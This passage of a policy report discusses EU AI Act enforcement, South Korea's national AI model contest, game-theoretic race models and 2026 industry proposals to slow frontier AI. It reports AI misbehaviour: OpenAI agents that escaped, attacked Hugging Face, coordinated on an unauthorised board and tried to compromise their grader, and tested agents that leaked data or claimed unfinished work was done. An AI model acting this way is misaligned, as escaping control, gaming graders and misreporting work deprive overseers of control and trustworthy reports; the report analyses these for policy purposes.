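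The proposal is not yet law. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* file, it follows the ordinary legislative procedure, so Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must agree on the text. The Commission published the proposal nine days before the US order against Fable 5, so the shutdown did not cause it. Supporters can now cite the shutdown as an example of the danger, however.

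### Where safety and sovereignty conflict

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pushed to raise the 10^25 threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts who worry about safety, including Yoshua Bengio, also wanted the Commission to revise it. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists the review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The consolidated text of July still has the old number.

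A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt the 405-billion-parameter model in the table. That could be sensible, because leading models now use far more compute and a small office should spend its time on the most capable ones. But it would be dangerous if the Commission stopped looking for smaller models with similar abilities. Whether a new threshold is a safety measure or a favour to local companies depends largely on how willing the Commission is to classify such models individually.

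Concessions based on a company's size are harder to justify on safety grounds. The Code allows simpler procedures for small and medium-sized developers, and the Omnibus extended exemptions elsewhere in the Act to somewhat larger firms. Less paperwork for a start-up is reasonable, but a model that can break into hospital networks is just as dangerous if a small European company made it.

American pressure could distort enforcement in the opposite direction. Soares reports that after the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension. If this pressure led the Commission to treat American developers more leniently, the AI Act would burden European companies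 most, since they cannot ask Washington for help. The Commission has not obviously done this so far, since it sent its questions about the summer's incidents to two American companies.

Dependence also makes the Commission's strongest power hard to use. Recalling a popular American model would cut off European banks and hospitals, much as the US order did in June. Regulators would hesitate to do this unless customers had another good model to switch to. Building European alternatives, even somewhat less capable ones, could therefore make the safety rules more credible.

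### Where they support each other

The AI Act gives Europe some influence over models built elsewhere. Any developer that puts a model on the EU market must comply, wherever it is based. CSET argues that this could improve safety worldwide, because training a frontier model costs so much that developers are unlikely to make a separate one for Europe. People in countries with no AI law of their own would then benefit from European tests.

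The argument is stronger for testing than for safeguards. Once a developer has tested a model for dangerous abilities, it has the results wherever it releases the model. But filters and other safeguards cost far less than training, and a company can vary them by country or customer. Anthropic, for example, released one underlying model with different safeguards as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The AI Act is least effective against foreign open-weight models, because the Commission cannot recall downloaded copies.

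The Commission is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Thorough tests take a lot of computing power, because testers need many long attempts to measure a model's success rate reliably. If the EU reserved part of its AI factories and gigafactories for this work, its own staff and independent researchers could examine open-weight models without asking anyone's permission.

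Computing power is not enough to evaluate closed models, because the developer holds the weights. In July the Commission adopted procedural rules for its own evaluations, including API access, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026). Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. Such teams could see failures that a company has not noticed or reported. But most of these companies are in the United States, so the EU would probably need American cooperation.

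## South Korea's programme to build national models

In June 2025 South Korea's science ministry launched a contest to build general-purpose AI models without relying on foreign ones. The ministry lends companies advanced chips, compares their models at intervals and drops the weakest teams. Three teams were still competing in December 2026. Their models remain well short of the contest's original goal, and the government is planning a second, much more expensive programme.

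### Five teams and the first cut

The programme aimed to build a model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, the phone company SK Telecom, the cloud division of the internet company Naver, the start-up Upstage, and NC AI, which belongs to a video game developer.

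The first evaluation, in January 2026, offered up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users' opinions. LG had the highest score in all three parts, with 90.2 points in total, according to ZDNet Korea's *LG AI연구원·SK텔레콤·업스테이지, 'K-AI' 1차 평가 통과* (2026). NC AI dropped out. Naver Cloud was among the top four, but the ministry disqualified it because its model was not original enough.

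The ministry had planned to keep four teams, so it invited new applications. Naver, NC AI and the internet company Kakao declined to apply. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) quotes an industry insider who said that many companies saw too little to gain to justify the risk. Motif Technologies, a start-up, became the fourth team in February.

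### What "built from scratch" means

Naver took its model's vision encoder, which turns images into numbers a language model can use, from Qwen 2.5 by the Chinese company Alibaba. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports that the ministry objected to fine-tuning foreign models. This makes the borrowing sound more extensive than it was, since Naver said it had trained the language model itself.

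A developer that trains a model from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts them through its own training. It may still copy a published architecture, the plan of how the model's layers connect, because the plan contains no learned knowledge. Another developer might copy the trained weights for one part of a model and train the rest. Fine-tuning starts from a complete trained model and adjusts it with much less data than training from scratch.

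| Method | What comes from another developer | What the team can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training from random weights | Perhaps the architecture, software or some data | Retrain any part and build the next version |
| Reusing one part | One trained ability, such as reading images | Retrain the rest, and replace the borrowed part with some effort |
| Fine-tuning another model | Most of the model's knowledge and abilities | Change how the model behaves, but not rebuild it |

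All three methods can protect a country from a sudden cut-off. A fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model keeps running on Korean computers whatever its original developer or a foreign government decides. The methods differ when the country later needs a successor or finds a deep flaw. If a borrowed encoder misreads certain X-rays, for example, the team may not know what images Alibaba trained it on. A team that started from random weights has its own training records and experience building a model.

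The contest's rule therefore tests how well teams can build models more than how well they are protected from a cut-off. Teams that meet it still depend on foreign technology because they train on Nvidia chips. They may also train on text generated by foreign models, and their own models could pick up some of the errors in it.

Outsiders find it hard to check whether a developer has derived its model from another. In January the head of another start-up accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by China's Zhipu, because a small group of weights in the two models looked very similar. But developers usually start those weights at the same value, so they can look similar in unrelated models too. Upstage showed its training records in public, and its accuser apologised.

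Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, admitted that the project had started without a complete set of rules (ZDNet Korea, *정부, 'K-AI' 2차 평가 재정비…"프롬 스크래치·오픈소스 기준 손본다"*, 2026). For the second round, the ministry's main test was whether a team that used open-source material had reset the weights and trained them itself (ZDNet Korea, *4파전 복원 나선 정부...2차 평가 승부처는 글로벌·독자성*). This test is clearer, but it treats borrowing one component much like borrowing a whole model. A strict reading of the rules removed Naver, one of the four best teams, from the contest.

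### How the best-performing model lost

In August the ministry eliminated Motif, whose model had the best benchmark results of the four. The scores below come from Segye Ilbo's *벤치마크 1위 모티프, '독파모' 탈락… “평가 기준 공개하라”*, with the users' scores calculated from the totals. The global index is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests. A Korean state agency runs the other benchmark.

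| Team | Global index (25) | Korean benchmark (15) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif's model scored 47 on the global index, the highest for any model from outside the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). LG's scored about 31. Converting the scores to contest points cut this 16-point lead to 4, and Motif lost more than those 4 points with users. Ryu said Motif's model was less usable and less applicable than the others.

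Those are reasonable things to want from a model that ministries and factories will use, but they are different from matching the world's best models. The index that measured progress towards that goal counted for only a quarter of the points. In effect, the contest rewarded companies that could get their models adopted, which favours firms with large existing services, such as SK Telecom.

The three remaining teams each received about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from 768 in the first half. Renting them for six months costs about 40 billion won per team, or roughly 30 million dollars, according to *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (유, 2026).

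### A target that moved away

The best Korean model trailed the world's leader by 19 points on the global index at the first evaluation and by 16 at the second, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. Motif's score of 47 was about 75% of the leader's 63. A Korean model would have needed 60 to reach 95%.

By early December, SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 9 on a new version of the index and Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 14, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 66, according to ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. A.X K2 went from about half the leader's score in August, when it scored above 31, to about 14%, though the two versions of the index are not directly comparable. A model's percentage of the leader's score depends on how hard the questions are, so "95% of the leading models" was an imprecise target.

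The same problem affects the government's claim that AI for Everyone, a public service due to launch on 15 December, performs 90% as well as paid foreign services. Critics want to know which services the government used for comparison and how it measured performance. Each group of companies running the service must use its own Korean models for at least half of the work and other Korean companies' models for at least 30%. The groups may use foreign models for a limited share, without state funding. The quota gives Korean developers customers and experience, but users may get worse answers if the domestic models are weaker.

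LG has improved quickly. In November it released K-EXAONE 2.5, which beat DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash by one or two points on three of four tests of AI agents but lost to the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on three of the four (이, 2026, *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*). Flash is a lighter version of DeepSeek's model, so these results do not show that LG has matched the best Chinese models. The ministry will choose two finalists in February 2027.

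*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate frontier programme is due to begin in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won (3.5 billion dollars). That is almost 40 times the half-year cost of chips for the three teams. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says the original contest serves industry and public bodies, while the new programme will respond to cyber threats and tackle problems that nobody could solve before. Critics doubt that both are necessary. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects that if the frontier model succeeds, companies and public bodies will choose it over the contest winners' models.

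Bae's division makes sense if the contest produces cheap, secure models that are good enough for everyday work, because a tax office does not need the world's most capable model. It makes less sense if both programmes keep trying to build frontier models. The government has not yet decided who will run the new programme or what the two finalists will receive from it.

### Safety testing and the AI Basic Act

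The contest had no separate safety score. The Korean benchmark, worth 15 of the 100 points, covered seven fields, including reliability. If the fields counted equally, reliability was worth about two points. The best and worst teams' scores on the whole benchmark differed by only 0.7 points, so it could hardly decide who advanced. Experts praised LG's risk management, but as part of a broader assessment. A team could apparently advance without passing any minimum test of whether its model helps with weapons or cyberattacks.

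The Korea AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024. According to its *AI Safety Assessment*, its remit includes models that could help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons or could evade human oversight. By August 2026 it had tested 42 Korean and foreign models, but none before release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for testing models before release.

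The institute listed the 42 models it tested and the kinds of tests it ran, but published detailed results for only one, Kakao's Kanana. Kanana beat Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on several safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both of those models dated from 2024, and Kanana was not an entrant in the national-model contest.

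이 (2026) reports in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that people in the industry suspect officials did not want to expose the gap between national and foreign models. This is plausible because the AI safety institute belongs to ETRI, a state research institute under the ministry that runs the contest, and ETRI itself joined NC AI's team. In June the safety institute's director promised to publish as much as possible from then on, unless a company refused.

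Under the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, developers of the most powerful models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. These duties apply only to models that are trained with at least 10^26 FLOP (ten times the EU's threshold), are state of the art, and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Separate rules on labelling AI-generated content and on high-impact uses apply to models of any size.

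The contest's chips are probably too few to reach that threshold. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at a precision often used for training. If 1,000 of them run at 40% of that speed for six months, or 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, they perform

1,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10^7 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

This estimate exceeds the EU threshold but is only a seventh of the Korean one. Companies can add their own chips or train at lower precision, so the estimate does not prove that every national model is exempt. The frontier programme could easily cross the Korean threshold. Using about 7,000 chips for six months would be enough, and would cost about 280 billion won, or 6% of the programme's budget.

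The penalties are weak. A developer that ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won (a little over 20,000 dollars), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The EU's maximum fine for a model developer is at least 15 million euros.

### Build, pool or spread the risk

India takes a less competitive approach, aiming for wide use of AI and some control over how it develops more than for a high world ranking. Its IndiaAI Mission has about a third of the budget of South Korea's frontier programme and pays for shared computing infrastructure and language tools. Private firms such as Sarvam AI build models, and a translation platform, Bhashini, makes digital services available in many Indian languages. Singh and Sengupta find India stronger in data, computing and norms than in control over models. They also warn that it lacks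 a coordinated way to update models and correct their biases after release, so a model that starts out Indian could gradually become dependent on foreign services.

Ryu told reporters in October that competing on equal terms with American companies was an unrealistic aim, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. He thought that about 5 trillion won from the state and a similar sum from private investors could produce a model close to China's best. The total, roughly 7 billion dollars, would be less than 1% of what large American technology companies were expected to spend on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026. The programme would still need foreign chips. Even the United States relies on chip factories in Taiwan, despite the 52 billion dollars in its CHIPS Act.

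Pooling money with other countries would go further. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve a meaningful choice. If four countries each contributed 3.5 billion dollars to one project, they would have four times the computing power that each could buy alone. If a leading developer's effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year, as assumed earlier, this would be worth ln 4 / ln 12.3 ≈ 0.55 years of progress, or between six and seven months. The partners would have to agree on who holds the weights, whose companies get the work and whether one member could cut off another. A member without its own copy of the model would still depend on other countries for access, as it would with a foreign supplier.

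A cheaper option is to keep buying foreign AI, but from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of cutting a country off in a given year. With two independent suppliers, the chance of losing both that year is 0.25%. If both are American and a single US government order would stop them together, the chance remains close to 5%. A Korean bank that uses both OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore better protected against a company's failure than against a government's decision. The two companies' models may also share many errors.

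A Dong-A Ilbo column drew a similar lesson from the June shutdown. It recommended that South Korea use domestic models in critical sectors, use several suppliers elsewhere, and make itself indispensable to the industry. The country has already partly achieved the last of these, since SK Hynix and Samsung are among the very few makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

The World Economic Forum recommends deciding layer by layer what to build, what to adapt and what to get from trusted partners. For most middle-sized states this is the most convincing advice, provided that they also plan for a partner withdrawing access. A country could use the best foreign models for ordinary work and keep a weaker one on its own computers for hospitals, the tax office and defence. The backup would need to do only those jobs, so it would not have to reach 95% of the leading model's performance.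 Officials would have to practise switching to it. South Korea's contest has probably already produced models that could serve as backups for some tasks, whatever their place in the rankings.

### More developers and safety coordination

A new national developer gives another government a company to protect and a reason to avoid rules that would slow that company down. South Korea shows some of this danger. Its ministry changed the development goals every six months to keep up with foreign models but set up no safety test before release. LG has published the weights of K-EXAONE 2.0, so it could not recall them if someone found a dangerous ability in the model. For now this probably adds little risk, because the weights of more capable Chinese models are also public. That would no longer be true if a South Korean frontier programme matched China's best models. Officials already describe the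 programme's future model as a strategic asset for national security, which could make them reluctant to share what they learn about it.

Building models also gives South Korea experts and computing power that it can use for safety work. In the first half of 2026 its safety institute and Singapore's jointly tested AI agents that handle sensitive data. They found that capable agents could still leak data while following ordinary instructions, and that some reported finishing work they had not done. In June the Korean institute agreed with OpenAI to share test methods and run joint evaluations in Korean, and the ministry signed a safety agreement with Anthropic. These tests could find faults that developers working mostly in English miss. But the institute could run them without a national champion, so they are a better reason to invest in testing than to build models.

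Having more developers could help safety if their governments make it a condition of support. The Korean ministry pays for the teams' chips, so it could, without a new law, require each finalist to give the safety institute its model several weeks before release and let the institute publish its test results. The state is also due to take a stake in the company or companies that build the frontier model, and it could write the same requirement into the investment contract.

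## Race models and the 2026 proposals to slow down together

Every national programme that aims for the frontier adds a developer with a reason to hurry. Mathematical models of such races show how each developer can sensibly take risks that all would prefer to avoid. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, but President Trump rejected the idea and subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement. Anthropic later delayed one training run on its own, which probably postponed dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

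### A race in which caution loses

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, representing its skill and resources, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum µ. The team then chooses its safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

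A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the widest possible difference in skill when µ is 1, but only a tenth as much when µ is 10.

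Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All teams choose the same safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's victory, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But in the cases in which it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

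*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

This point is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Teams take more risks in a race of five than in a race of two because each expects to lose four times out of five anyway, so it has less to protect.

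Suppose one team becomes completely safe while the other stays at 50%. The safe team wins only if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than 0.5, which happens one time in eight. The chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44% (7/8 × 0.5), and the safe team's expected result halves, from 0.25 to 0.125. If both teams were completely safe, there would be no disaster and each could expect 0.5. Both teams would therefore gain from an agreement, but neither gains by becoming safe alone.

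Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to examine another remedy, in which developers promise to give away much of their profits if those profits become extremely large.

### How information can raise the risk

The chance of disaster usually rises when teams learn more about each other. The table shows this chance for µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

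| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a safety below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff below *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*), so it has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety of at most Δ/*e* without being overtaken. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows only 30% safety. The average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, which produces the 67% and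 83% risks in the table.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, because it expects to be behind. Disasters then happen mainly when every team is weak, and that is less likely when there are more teams. If skill matters enough, five teams can be safer than two. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two.

Without an agreement, knowing that a rival is close encourages a team to cut corners. Developers should not necessarily hide their progress, though, because secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Once an agreement is in place, each side also needs to see whether the other is keeping it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make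 a slower pace harder to sustain.

### When a subsidy makes the race safer

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager study what happens when a government changes what developers pay for compute. In their model, each developer divides its spending between performance and safety. They find that a government can make the chance of disaster as low as it likes by giving a single developer a large enough subsidy.

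Smaller subsidies can do harm. Subsidising the more productive developer is often better for safety than giving the same money to its competitors. Subsidising the developer most worried about safety typically helps if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its competitors think it is. If it is only somewhat more worried, the subsidy often makes everyone less safe.

The earlier formula *s* = Δ/*e* suggests that a medium-sized subsidy to a trailing team makes the race closer, while an overwhelming one ends it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, enmity is at its maximum, and money can raise a team's capability by any amount. A subsidy that adds 0.2 to the second team's capability cuts the lead to 0.1 and the leader's safety to 10%. A subsidy of 0.6 puts the second team ahead by 0.3, which brings safety back to 30%. The second team needs a subsidy of 1.3 to get a lead of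 1 and be completely safe.

Jensen and colleagues also find that making compute more expensive for developers that are otherwise alike promotes safety only if performance grows faster with scale than safety does. In that case, developers who buy less compute lose more performance than safety. American chip controls differ because they raise the price for only one side.

Britain's and South Korea's programmes are too small to change the race at the frontier in either direction. A subsidy large enough to end the race would have to outweigh the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies already spend each year, and a rival government might respond with its own subsidy. The result also concerns only the risk of disaster, and a country that depends on the subsidised winner could still lose access to the winner's AI.

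### How well the assumptions fit

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single prize, which fits the present market poorly. Several companies sell frontier models at once, and Mythos Preview lost its lead within months. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers that share the market in each round in proportion to their speed and also compete for a final prize. Those that ignore safety are faster, but they earn nothing from the market if they are caught.

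Suppose ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast as its one careful rival, so it gets 60% of the market instead of half, but loses all of it if exposed. Leaving aside the final prize and the cost of precautions, ignoring safety increases its expected share only if the chance of exposure is below one in six, because 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. By making exposure more likely, independent testing can therefore change what developers do even if nobody limits their speed.

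The assumption of a single prize could become more accurate if AI systems can build better AI systems, because a small lead may then grow until nobody can catch up. Trump described the competition this way in September, telling an audience that there would be "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Safety measures sometimes slow a company down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic, cites an October post by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Amodei also believes in a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then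 almost always become more interested in that practice. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, similarly argues that customers will not buy a dangerous product. Both arguments work best for practices that outsiders can see. For example, a customer who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets would not notice if it could also help somebody make a weapon.

Real races also have later rounds. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in which the unsafe option was faster. They responded to what their opponent had done earlier, so one player's caution could encourage the other's. But players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The experiment involved neither governments nor the risk of a real disaster, but if trailing states behave the same way, a large American lead could make American developers more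 careful and Chinese ones less so. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this danger because, in that model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that cuts corners risks a setback only for itself, so it has its own reason to be careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the pressure to race into impatience, the hazard that developers create for each other, and the contest for first place. A developer with no rivals would still be impatient, so a heavily subsidised national champion might still move too fast.

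The number of teams in the race is hard to determine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries. Very few are close to the frontier, and only teams that could plausibly finish first affect how much risk the leader takes.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Critics including Verity Harding, who used to lead DeepMind's policy work, object that calling AI development a race helps to make it one. Whether this can happen depends on how much a state gains by racing. The table shows one state's results when it holds back or races against a single rival. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the first comparison.

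| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Race, if the danger is moderate | 4 | 2 |
| Race, if the danger is greater | 2.5 | 1.5 |

If the danger is moderate, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and talk doesn't change either side's best choice. If the danger is greater, a state does better by matching its rival, whether the rival races or holds back. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. In this case, a politician who convinces each side that the other is already racing can start a race that neither wanted.

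In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that the real situation is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that people may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing promotes secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

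The reply is that companies compete for customers, investors and researchers whether or not anyone calls it a race. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that a rival can release a better model in any week that a company waits. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Competition gave the company a reason to do this without any prompting from politicians.

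Harding's objection is therefore stronger for governments than for companies. A company loses sales within weeks of falling behind. A state's loss depends much more on what it expects its rival to do with a lead, and leaders can change that expectation by what they say.

### The staff statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives. According to the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, but they did not ask for an immediate one. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

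Their main concern was AI that automates AI research, because capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, identify three claims behind the statement: companies are close to fully automating this research, doing so would be seriously dangerous, and being able to slow it down is a good way to handle the danger. Fist and Khan are unsure how far these claims are right, but think the government should take steps that would do little harm if the fears turn out to be exaggerated. The official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic supported the statement. A day later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of a "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

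The danger had become more concrete that month, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 agents escaped. Hundreds of them took part in the attack, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI paused some training and its work on its next model, Astra. In September, a few days after OpenAI released Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

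### Amodei's three steps and the first replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can now learn from present models what can go wrong, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

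He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, continuing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators check safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how models are trained.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

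The steps do not have to happen in strict order. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which Amodei compared to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The other two steps needed cooperation from rivals or governments.

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed agreement on the same day. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI also promised to let evaluators in. Zuckerberg replied without endorsing a slowdown. Trump rejected the companies' calls and called attempts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". He asked why companies would want rules that could bankrupt them, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

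On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of each company's board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is not legally enforceable, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance. Trump accepted something close to Amodei's first step, but he did not accept the slowdown that the evaluators were supposed to verify.

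### The antitrust problem

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that reduce an industry's output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that the Act might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin the work.

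Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, which made subscriptions less valuable. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's reply (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The companies can answer that agreeing with an essay is not a deal. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to all the companies asking Congress for regulation.

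Lawyers disagree about how strong such a case is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies trapped themselves by talking about a slowdown. He says they could have agreed on safety procedures and treated any delay in releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run and that the law protects such agreements. The law firm Holland & Knight finds that existing law on joint research protects them only partly.

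Neither Congress nor the administration offered the companies an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel. In October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration called the companies' bid for a broad exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out new competitors.

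These suspicions are reasonable. Slower progress has no downside in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because the model includes no customers who would benefit from better AI. Cooperation among competitors can also make products worse. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies could likewise use safety talks to agree on weak safeguards. A public limit on every developer would avoid much of this difficulty, because the companies would not need an agreement among themselves.

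### China as the team outside the agreement

An agreement among American companies alone would leave Chinese developers free to continue. If two American companies and one Chinese company race with no knowledge of any company's capability, including their own, with µ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster in the model is 67%. The chance falls to 50% if the two American companies act as one team, and to zero only if all three companies cooperate. The calculation ignores the American lead of about half a year, which would allow some extra caution.

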